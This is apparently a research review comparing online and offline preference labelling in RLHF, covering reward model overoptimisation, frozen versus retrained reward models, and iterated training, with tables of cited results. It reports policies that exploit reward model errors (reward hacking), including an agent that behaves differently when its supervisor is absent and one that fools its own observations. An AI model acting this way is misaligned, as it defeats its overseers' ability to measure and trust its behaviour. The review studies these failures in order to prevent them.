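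McKinney and colleagues compared the clips used to train two of these reward models. With 8 million steps, the first agent soon ran well, and its clips mostly had high true reward. With 1 million steps, it improved slowly, and its clips covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. The researchers suggest that the 8-million-step dataset has too few comparisons from the transition between low and high reward. A fresh agent begins by flailing on the ground and needs a reward that distinguishes a bad attempt from a slightly less bad one. A model fitted almost entirely to good running has learned little about that difference. This remains a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't add the missing clips to see whether the fresh agents recovered.

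The result complicates the case for labelling the current policy's behaviour. In all of these runs, the labels came from states that the current policy visited, and the first agent did well. But together the labels covered only the states that one agent visited during training, and the faster that agent improved, the less they covered of its early behaviour. This may not matter to someone who only wants the first agent, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reuse the reward model with another agent. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for the agent trained alongside it has really learned a policy, with the reward function as an aid to learning it.

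They also report that the effect did not appear in a ten-by-ten grid where the agent earns 10 for reaching one corner. Longer training did not make fresh agents significantly worse, and they did slightly better than the originals. The directly measured distance between the learned and true reward functions began to rise after 400,000 steps, so the reward model was getting less accurate without any visible harm. They attribute this to the simplicity of the grid, where the agent either finds the best policy every time or fails to explore and learns nothing, which leaves little room for gradual decline.

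### Two rooms and an average of five reward models

The failure is easier to see in another grid, which is twenty cells by twenty. A wall with a two-cell gap divides it into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The first agent learns this and mostly stays there, so the comparisons contain little about the outside room. McKinney and colleagues found that the reward model wrongly gave some outside cells high scores, occasionally higher than those of any inside cell.

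The first agent was unaffected. For the fresh agents, the researchers directly computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward, a method that finds a high-scoring cell wherever it is. Some of these agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

Averaging five reward models, each fitted to a random resample of the comparisons, removed the failures. Across 20 runs, every fresh agent did at least as well as the agent that had produced its data. Averaging adds no information about the outside room, but it makes extreme scores there less likely. If the five models' errors were independent, averaging would shrink the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt5$, to about 45% of its size. A cell that one model scores far too high then tends to average below the inside room, because the other four score it lower.

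It is unclear how far this carries over to harder problems. The models share most of their data, so they can all make the same mistake, which averaging would not correct. Christiano and colleagues averaged three models by default, and their agents still did poorly on early labels. Ibarz and colleagues used a single model, so we don't know whether averaging would have prevented the collapses they saw. McKinney and colleagues tested averaging only in grids and say they don't know whether the failures in Atari have the same cause as theirs.

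### Frozen reward models that work

A reward model can be badly wrong outside its data without ruining the policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a reward model to an expert's play in a small grid, where the agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block. The agent hides the block when it stands on it, and the model learned something close to "1 if no goal block is visible, otherwise 0". That works well with one goal. With two goals, one block always remains in view, but the model still gives slightly more reward for reaching a goal (about 0) than for anything else.

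Those numbers are wrong, yet agents trained on them in the two-goal grid did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that this would change if the grid also contained an object that removed all the goals, because training on the model would lead the agent straight to it. The damage therefore depends on whether the agent can reach a state that the model ranks above the right one, which can differ between two environments even if the model is equally inaccurate in both.

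A more recent test mostly favours freezing the reward model. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested agents on seven tasks in which the reward the agent observes has a flaw. Three of the tasks came from earlier work. In their version of Reacher, for instance, a simulated arm should move to a target but also gets a bonus of 50 for holding still in one small region. They fitted a reward model to data without the flaw, froze it, and kept training the policy in the flawed task. The table compares ten runs per task with agents trained on the true reward.

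| Task | Data for the reward model | True performance with the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A version without the flaw | Matches training on the true reward |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A version without the flaw | Matches |
| Absent Supervisor | A version without the flaw | Collapses: 9 of 10 runs fall below the worst true-reward run |
| Tomato Watering | A version without the flaw | Drops, while the observed reward rises |
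| Reacher | A random policy | Matches |
| Ant | A random policy | Matches on average, but one run collapses |
| HalfCheetah | A random policy | Matches |

The three robotics rows used very different feedback from the 2017 ablation, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict even though the data in both came from untrained behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues fitted their models to the numerical reward at every step, which, unlike a comparison, shows how much better one step is than another. Simulated robots also tend to have simple rewards. A model that has learned from random twitching that forward speed is good can predict the reward for running roughly correctly, even with no running in its data. Winning a point in Pong is a different kind of event from losing one, so a model can't extrapolate from losing to winning in the same way.

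One of the failures was in Absent Supervisor, where the shortest route crosses a cell that the agent should never use. A supervisor was always present in the reward model's training data but is absent half the time in the full task, so half of the episodes are unlike anything the model was fitted to. In the Ant run that collapsed, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted return was far above any possible true return. Only one run in ten collapsed, so average performance hardly changed. But a developer who trains a single policy could get the run that collapses, so the occasional collapse matters more than the "matches" in the table suggests.

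Freezing the reward model did well here partly because, as Opryshko and colleagues note, one that kept learning without a filter would have fitted the flawed bonus. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, the synthetic rater's labels were always correct. New labels help if their source still judges correctly when the policy does something strange, but old labels may be more trustworthy if the policy can corrupt the source. In Tomato Watering, stepping into a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, so a rater who saw only what the agent sees would be fooled as well.

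### Repeated rounds with human raters

All of these comparisons rely on computed rewards somewhere, except the small human-labelled runs in Atari. The largest attempt in simulation with real people was DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), which trained agents to follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated 3D house. Pairs of clips were hard to compare because any two conversations involve different rooms and requests, so raters watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent got closer to its goal or further from it. Each mark became a preference between an earlier and a later moment of the same recording.

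The main agent first learned by imitating people, then trained with a frozen reward model fitted to about 5 million marks on some 365,000 episodes. It succeeded in 89% of live interactions, 93% of the human rate and significantly more than imitation alone achieved. Training also kept rewarding the agent for resembling the human recordings, which probably limited how much its behaviour could differ from the behaviour that raters had marked.

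They then repeated the process on one task, building a tower. People asked the imitation-trained agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the episodes. They trained a reward model on these marks and used it to train a first agent. People then gave instructions to this agent in another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked. They trained a second reward model on both sets of marks and used it to train a second agent. Human judges scored each agent higher than the one before it, and the second scored higher than people did at the same task.

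Abramson and colleagues argue that a reward model is useful only near the current policy, so annotation has to continue as training proceeds. The tower result is consistent with this, but a simpler difference could also explain it: the second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first. Fitting a second reward model to another 66,000 episodes from the original imitation agent would help separate these explanations, because it would have the same amount of data but none from the improved policy. The experiment did not include this comparison, or one in which an agent trains for longer on the first reward model.

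The second agent's starting point may have helped for a different reason. This agent started again from the imitation-trained agent instead of continuing from the first, so it had to pass through behaviour like that in the first 55,000 episodes before reaching behaviour like that in the other 66,000. The reward model had marks on both. The fresh agents in HalfCheetah lacked this advantage when the data came from a first agent that had improved quickly, because few of the comparisons covered the stage where a fresh agent had to begin.

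## Evidence from language models on new samples and new labels

In most of the simulator experiments, the policy kept producing new behaviour, and the researchers varied whether anyone labelled it. Some language model experiments make the same comparison, but more of them keep the human labels fixed and vary whether the model trains on its own new responses. Papers call both kinds of training "online", and both usually beat the offline alternative. New responses help a policy make better use of a reward model, but only new labels can reveal the reward model's errors.

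### Fresh labels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on four tasks. The two style tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a happy tone or with vivid description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters picked the best of four responses to each prompt.

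In the online version, raters kept labelling the current policy's responses during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, raters labelled only the original model's responses, and the reward model then stayed frozen. The policy wrote new responses in both versions, so the comparison varies which responses people labelled, with the total number of labels held equal. Scale AI, the company whose raters supplied the training labels, also supplied the votes on which policy wrote better. Ziegler and colleagues call this perilous, because a policy can win such votes by fitting those raters' habits. The results were:

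| Task | Labels in each version | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction has 71% for Reddit summaries, but its results table has 64%.)

Later labels probably had little to correct in the style tasks. Policies trained on 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained on 20,000, and the researchers kept the style policies at a fixed KL divergence from the original model, which limited how far their outputs could move from the labelled text.

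The summarisation result is less secure than the two similar percentages make it seem. On Reddit posts, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between training runs can probably shift these figures by about ten points. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that online training's lead on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, may be largely noise.

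The raters also rewarded copying, which the researchers did not intend. On Reddit posts, the online policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. On news, the figures were 98% and 84%. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers missed this partly because live collection made quality control harder, since a careless rater's labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains, as Anthropic and Meta later did.

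*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, which was a reason to keep collecting labels. On held-out comparisons, the difference between the helpfulness model's scores for two responses closely predicted how often raters preferred the higher-scoring one. But the model was less accurate when both responses had high scores, partly because the data contained few responses that good.

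Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models scored the policy similarly until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave it higher scores than the other did, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors particular to one half of the data. As they point out, this test misses any error that the two models share.

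They responded by having crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies and retraining roughly once a week for about five weeks, which added 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness. Training tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without these labels, but the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

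A controlled experiment removed both differences. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. A second was trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally among responses from the original model, the trained policies, and a system that generated several responses (usually 16) and kept the one an earlier reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Both policies generated their own responses during reinforcement learning, so the advantage came from the labelled data.

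The improvement may not have come entirely from labelling newer behaviour, however. Bai and colleagues say that the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and that the workers' quality probably improved. The newer labels may therefore have been better regardless of which responses they covered.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. They write that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade as the policy changes, so they gathered comparisons on the latest version before training the next. The steady improvement across versions is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because each new version also had more data, and reward-model accuracy was still rising with the amount of data.

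The developers also checked for overoptimisation by scoring the policies with a second reward model, trained on a range of public datasets. The two reward models had not diverged, and they suggest that regular updates may have helped.

Accuracy on a new policy's responses is an imperfect sign of whether a reward model is out of date. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with raters on 80.7% of pairs when they judged one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they judged the difference negligible or were unsure. A good policy produces more of these close pairs. Anthropic's final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of the original model's responses and 67% accurate on comparisons of the trained policies' responses, although it had trained on both. Some of the fall in accuracy over successive rounds may therefore come from closer choices, which would remain hard after retraining.

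### New responses without new judgements

Many online runs use no fresh human labels: as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, a reward model fitted beforehand typically supplies the feedback. Tang and colleagues tested what this kind of online training contributes, using a large model in place of the human rater:

1. They fitted an 11-billion-parameter preference model to a public dataset of human comparisons and used it to relabel the whole dataset. This "golden" model defined the correct answer from then on.
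2. For offline training, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. For online training, they fitted a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, to the same relabelled pairs. The policy then wrote pairs of responses, the smaller preference model picked the winners, and the policy trained on those choices.
4. The golden model compared each finished policy's responses with those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts.

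The labeller in the online runs was trained only on data that the offline policy also had. The golden model labelled none of the new responses during training, so the experiment varies the samples but keeps the underlying labels the same. The online and offline runs both used the IPO loss, which is closely related to DPO.

The comparison covered four datasets: summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chat models' answers. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally produced a better policy than offline training. Its best result was higher on all four datasets, although the margins were smaller on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Offline training had the advantage of a search over training settings, while online training used a single configuration.

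One possible reason is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run with its label, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but training on the shuffled pairs improved little on ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. Performance held up under a small amount of shuffling but deteriorated with more, so the responses need to come from roughly the current policy, though not exactly the latest update.

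Better responses did not solve the problem either. The researchers took pairs of responses from the finished online policy, had the golden model label them, and trained a new policy on them offline from the usual starting point. Its win rate stayed low, even though the responses were good and the labels were new and correct. Pairs that included a response from the starting policy worked better than pairs from two later policies. As with the kart driver's demonstrations, good examples helped little when they were far from what the learner was doing.

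Results were more mixed in a set of runs with a different loss, which trained the policy only to imitate the winner of each pair, with no pressure to make the loser less likely. Online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, though not on Chatbot Arena. But training on the shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. The order of the data may matter mainly for losses, such as IPO, that push the probabilities of the two responses apart.

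When Tang and colleagues scaled the policy up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed only slowly and did not close. They did not use the strongest models of the time, so the trend might not hold for stronger ones.

### Why a better classifier can write worse responses

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, training increases the quantity

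$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. (IPO aims for a set value, so that the quantity does not grow without limit.) If it is positive, the policy has ranked the pair correctly.

Tang and colleagues found that, by this measure, offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the fixed comparisons correctly and online policies stayed slightly below 50%, but the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, more accurate classification did not predict better responses.

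For example, suppose the starting policy gives each of two responses a probability of 1%, and after training the winning response has 0.5% and the losing response 0.1%. The quantity above has risen from 0 to $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, so the policy now ranks the pair correctly, but it is half as likely as before to write the winning response. The 1.4 percentage points of probability that the two responses lost have gone to other responses, and this comparison does not show whether those are any good.

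In the experiments, the winning responses from the fixed dataset did become less likely over time, most steeply in offline training. Online training can correct the side effects, because if a bad response gains probability, the policy will start to produce it and the reward model can give it a low score. Offline training never scores the policy's new responses, so mistakes can grow without affecting the loss.

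### Learning to judge and learning to write

The reward model's scores on new responses still come from the old comparisons, so it is not obvious why they should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions they don't. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for a reward $r$ under a KL penalty of strength 1, taking logarithms of the exponential formula given earlier shows that, for two responses to the same prompt,

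$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference on the left, and DPO replaces it with the expression on the right. If reward models and policies can represent the same set of preferences, and training finds the exact optimum, then fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

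Real training did not behave this way. Swamy and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using both offline and online DPO. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 responses to each prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. As in the work by Tang and colleagues, this added new samples but no new human labels. The online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. An extra pass through the old comparisons did not close the gap, so more training steps alone did not explain it.

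Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. A few comparisons might be enough to learn the check but not all the turns. The policy can then learn the turns by training against the check, rather than learning every turn from the data.

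A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Scoring responses to nearly three times as many prompts barely improved the policy, so the benefit of new responses does not seem to come from their sheer quantity.

Swamy and colleagues then tested tasks on which the advantage of online training should disappear. They asked for two-word summaries, which are much easier to write, and online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the words and order of a reference. A model would need to know the reference summary to judge by that standard, and could then simply write it out. Online training did not improve the results on this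 task, but another pass of offline training improved them slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

Summary length might also explain the result of the two-word test. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the policy has less room to move beyond what the fixed data covers. The ROUGE-L test avoids this objection because its summaries were of ordinary length.

Tang and colleagues attribute the advantage to on-policy sampling itself, while Swamy and colleagues argue that sampling cannot add information about human preferences. The two accounts may be compatible. An easily learned reward model could pick up guidance from the comparisons that the offline policy misses, and the policy may be able to use that guidance only on responses close to its own. This limit would explain why the shuffled data, which the same reward model had labeled, helped so little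 with IPO.

### Where offline training keeps up

Offline training can match online training when its fixed responses are sampled from the starting policy. Swamy and colleagues made such a dataset by sampling pairs from their starting policy and asking GPT-4o to label them. A batch of online training from the same policy then did only about as well as offline DPO. The online training in effect relabelled the same kind of responses with a reward model instead of GPT-4o.

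Online training may therefore usually do better partly because other models wrote the fixed datasets. But that was not the whole reason in this case. The policy trained with offline DPO improved further when the researchers sampled new responses from it and trained it on the reward model's rankings of those responses.

This procedure falls between fully offline and fully online training, since the samples are all collected in one batch before the policy trains on them. Tang and colleagues' finding that training tolerates light shuffling also suggests that a developer may get much of the benefit by refreshing the responses occasionally, which is considerably simpler than generating them continuously.

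More frequent sampling can produce worse results. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same separate reward model. For online DPO, the reward model scored 16 new responses per prompt. The offline policy rose to about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there. The online policy stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more.

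*CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps learning to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Scoring one fixed set of responses limits this loop. The explanation is plausible and agrees with the theory of overoptimisation, but unstable training could also have hurt the online policy's performance. The result isn't evidence against collecting new labels, because neither version used any.

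Chatbot Arena was also an exception in several of Tang and colleagues' tests. Imitating the winning answers in its fixed dataset worked about as well as online training, perhaps because the answers users voted on were already good enough to copy.

### What only new labels can correct

Online training against a frozen reward model still helps only up to a point. In the runs by Tang and colleagues, the policy's win rate rose, peaked and then fell as it moved away from the starting policy. Over the same period, the smaller preference model's judgments of the policy's responses matched the golden model's less and less often. Some of that decline may have occurred because the paired responses were closer in quality, but the falling win rate shows that the policy was getting worse.

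More samples cannot repair such an error. Each new clip of the racing agent spinning on the spot gets another high score until raters mark such clips down and the reward model retrains. Sorting the experiments by what differed between their versions shows which of them bear on this:

| Experiment | Did the policy's training samples differ? | Did the rater's labels differ? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
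| Ziegler and colleagues, online and offline collection | No, new responses in both | Yes | Tie on style, newer labels ahead on summaries |
| Bai and colleagues, equal-sized datasets | No, new responses in both | Yes | Mixture with newer labels ahead |
| *Llama 2*, successive versions | Yes | Yes, and more of them | Steady improvement, cause not isolated |
| Tang and colleagues, online and offline training | Yes | No | Online ahead |
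| Tang and colleagues, pairs from the finished policy | Yes | Yes | Low win rate |
| Swamy and colleagues, online and offline DPO | Yes | No | Online ahead on ordinary summaries |
| *CroCo*, online and offline DPO | Yes | No, same reward model | Offline ahead |

The best evidence that new labels help language models comes from the top two rows. It is older and weaker than the evidence on new samples. The training runs were noisy in one case, and the group of raters changed in the other. The more recent experiments are better controlled, but they cannot show what happens when a person corrects the reward model.

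The table also doesn't show which effect is larger. Swamy and colleagues found that online training led by 10 to 12 percentage points whether they used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them. Ziegler and colleagues found that training with newer labels won 64% to 36% on the same kind of task. But the models, judges and training methods differ, so the numbers can't be compared. A direct test would train one policy offline, a second online against a frozen reward model, and a third online with fresh labels, all from the same starting point and with the same total number of human comparisons.

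New samples and new labels are both limited by what the policy generates. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does.

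## How new labels are combined with old ones in repeated training

By the second round of labelling, a developer has two sets of comparisons, an outdated reward model, and a policy that may have learned to exploit that model. The developer can keep, merge or discard each of these. Anthropic and Meta made these choices while building large assistants. Many other things also changed between rounds, so we can't tell from their results which choices mattered. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the choices separately, with much smaller models, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

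### One round as an algorithm

Training starts from an original policy that has learned from demonstrations. Each round then has seven steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues sample only the latest policy, because sampling earlier ones again costs more and adds little to the comparisons they already have. If the latest policy's responses are nearly identical, the pairs contain little information.
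2. Ask the rater which response in each pair is better. If the raters change between rounds, the new labels may follow a different standard from the old ones.
3. Combine the new comparisons with the old ones. The reward model can train on the latest set, on all sets pooled together, or on a fixed-size sample from all of them. Using only the latest set discards what raters said about earlier behaviour, while pooling costs more in every round.
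4. Train the reward model. Wolf and colleagues start from the same pretrained checkpoint each time. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also avoids fine-tuning the previous round's models further, because repeated training on the same data can cause overfitting.
5. Turn the reward models from all rounds into one reward. The options are to use the latest model, average the models' scores, take the lowest score, or average their parameters. An old model can bring back an error that the latest one has corrected.
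6. Choose where the policy starts: from the original policy, from the latest one, or from a point in between. Continuing from the latest policy saves computation but keeps its bad habits.
7. Train the policy against the reward, which stays frozen until the next round, and return to step 1.

### A small experiment with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and measured true quality. Their set-up largely follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which explains that the gold model is much larger so that it is too complex for the reward models to capture fully, as human preferences are.

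In each round, the gold model compared responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Every configuration ran for four rounds, nearly all with eight random seeds. One seed took about 35 hours on a single A100 GPU, plus 18 hours for the gold model to score the results.

The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so a KL divergence of 200 subtracts 0.02 from the reward. A reward difference of that size would change a Bradley-Terry prediction from 50% to 50.5%. The experiment is therefore closer to a stress test than to ordinary training, where a stronger penalty or an early stop usually limits how far the policy moves.

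### Pooling the comparisons

Training the reward model on all comparisons collected so far gave the best results, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of training on only the latest set. The ranking was the same in the second round. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample made little difference.

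The pooled reward model had both more data and more varied data. By the fourth round it trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the other two trained on 1,000 each. The fixed-size sample was as varied as the pooled data, with about 250 comparisons from each round, but it barely beat the latest set, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from the amount of data. This fits earlier findings, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also mentions, that more training data reduces overoptimisation. Pooling is still good advice, since the developer has already paid for the old labels.

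### Why later rounds avoid the collapse

In the first round, the policy's gold score fell steeply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original one kept positive scores at similar divergences, however the researchers combined the comparisons.

A divergence of 200 puts the trained policy far from the original. Over a response of 256 tokens, the longest that Wolf and colleagues allowed, it means that the trained policy makes each token it writes about 2.2 times as likely, on a geometric average, as the original policy would. The first reward model was trained only on the original policy's responses, so its scores in this region were extrapolations. The second round's comparisons came from the policy that the first round had produced, so they covered this region. The gold model ranked the bad responses lower, and the next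 reward model was trained on those labels. When the policy was retrained from its original starting point, the same mistakes no longer earned high scores.

The extra data cannot fully explain the improvement. The fourth reward model, when trained on only the latest comparisons, used 1,000 labels, as many as the first, and the same gold model supplied both sets. The policies trained against these two reward models also started from the same point. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses. DeepMind's tower-building experiment lacked this equal-sized comparison, and a change of raters complicated Anthropic's. Wolf and colleagues ran only four seeds of this configuration, but the disappearance of a collapse is easier to detect than a small gain.

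The protection covers only roughly the kinds of responses in the new data. Wolf and colleagues tested this by comparing the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold model's, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The usual comparison of averages can miss errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most to the policy. The two distributions grew more alike as the policy approached the kind of responses in the reward model's data, then diverged again at higher KL. This happened in every round, fastest in the first. A later reward model can therefore still fail if the policy trains against it for long enough.

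### Merging the reward models

A developer can also train a separate reward model on each round's comparisons and combine the models' scores, instead of pooling the comparisons. In the racing example, suppose the first model scores spinning on the spot at 1.5, later models correctly score it at −1, and all of them score ordinary driving at 0. The average score for spinning is 0.25 in the second round, still higher than for driving, and falls to about −0.17 in the third. Taking the lowest score would stop the exploit in the second round, but one mistakenly low score could then discourage good behaviour in every later round. The developer would also have to put the models on a common scale first, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves each one's zero point arbitrary.

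With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as pooling the comparisons. Averaging scores requires running every reward model during policy training, while averaging parameters leaves only one model to run.

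The five models that McKinney and colleagues averaged in their grid were all trained on resamples of the same data. Here, each model was trained on data from a different part of the policy's history and may be badly wrong about the rest. A larger model might extrapolate better beyond its own part, which could explain why merging worked better at the larger size, but the experiment doesn't test this.

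### Where the policy starts again

Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. With the same fixed-size sampling of comparisons, a restarted policy improved in every round, while a policy that continued from its previous state overoptimised again in the second round. The continued policy's average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

A corrected reward model may not be enough to fix such a policy. Suppose the racing agent now spins in 99.99% of its clips, and the new reward model scores everything correctly. Training can reinforce ordinary driving only when it appears in the agent's samples. With 256 samples per batch, the number in Wolf and colleagues' settings, about one batch in 39 would include any. New labels would help little, because an average of only 0.2 out of 1,000 pairs of the agent's clips would compare ordinary driving with spinning.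 Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to the policy's loss of variety during prolonged training.

Wolf and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the same policy, so their results may understate how much new labels could help a policy whose responses have become less varied. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* compares the updated policy's responses with the previous policy's, which would restore some of the contrast within each pair.

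They also tried a compromise, which starts each round from a weighted average of the parameters of the previous starting point and the previous trained policy:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}}=(1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}}+\eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 continues from the trained policy, while a smaller value undoes part of the last round's training. This version improved steadily on average, but it could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. It did much better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might eventually match or overtake restarting, which discards all the policy training from earlier rounds and so limits how far the policy can improve.

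Continuing to train the same policy may be safe if it has not yet overoptimised. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps training the policy but periodically resets the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy. If the reward model is fixed and each stage of training between resets converges fully, the exponential formula from earlier gives the same final policy after $i$ stages with penalty strength $\beta$ as after one stage with strength $\beta/i$. In practice, resetting the reference worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is already accurate. Unlike Wolf and colleagues' rounds, the resets need no new labels, but they can't correct the reward model.

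Restarting is also risky, because the reward model may not suit a fresh policy, as the HalfCheetah experiments showed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this by training fresh policies on repaired reward functions in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The fresh policies did nearly as well as possible in all three. But in glucose monitoring, their performance deteriorated when they trained for many more steps than the repair had used. This supports the idea that the length of training, and not only the new starting point, contributed to the failures of frozen reward models in Atari. The paper recommends training a fresh policy for about as many steps as the repair used.

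### Why the gains level off

Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. One reason may be that each round added proportionally less data. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, the second round doubles the pooled data, the third increases it by half, and the fourth by a third. Larger batches in later rounds or larger reward models might have postponed the plateau.

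Another reason is that a policy can exploit ordinary noise even where labels are plentiful. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when it is optimised. In the extremal form, the measure breaks down far from the data. In the regressional form, selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. For example, if a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in true quality. Under some assumptions, they predict that repeated rounds reduce the extremal form but not the regressional one. Wolf and colleagues' results are consistent with this, though such simple noise would more easily explain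 a persistent gap between the two scores than a fall in true quality.

Repeated rounds of training may never converge. Suppose answers get better with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". It learns the first rule from comparisons of short answers, so the policy writes very long ones. It then learns the second rule from comparisons of those long answers, and if the developer discards the earlier labels, the policy goes back to writing very short answers. A reward model is stable if it stays the same when refitted to the behaviour it produces. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. They point out that policy training generally breaks this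 condition.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, go further and argue that retraining can reinforce the errors a policy exploits. In their analysis, a policy that looked ahead would optimise not just the current reward but

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\,I(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters change when response $y$ gets slightly more weight in the training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would raise the policy's average score. The second term is negative for a response whose label would lower the policy's future scores. A policy trained to account for future labels would therefore avoid exploits that the next round of labels would expose. Ordinary training leaves out this term, so Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty that approximates it. They report that the penalty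 prevents the collapse in small controlled environments and in training a language model with 1 billion parameters.

Their small-scale tests suggest that the collapse is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. Wolf and colleagues used very small reward models, but their restarted policies kept improving, perhaps because each restart interrupted the feedback loop. The theory also assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit, which neural networks generally lack.

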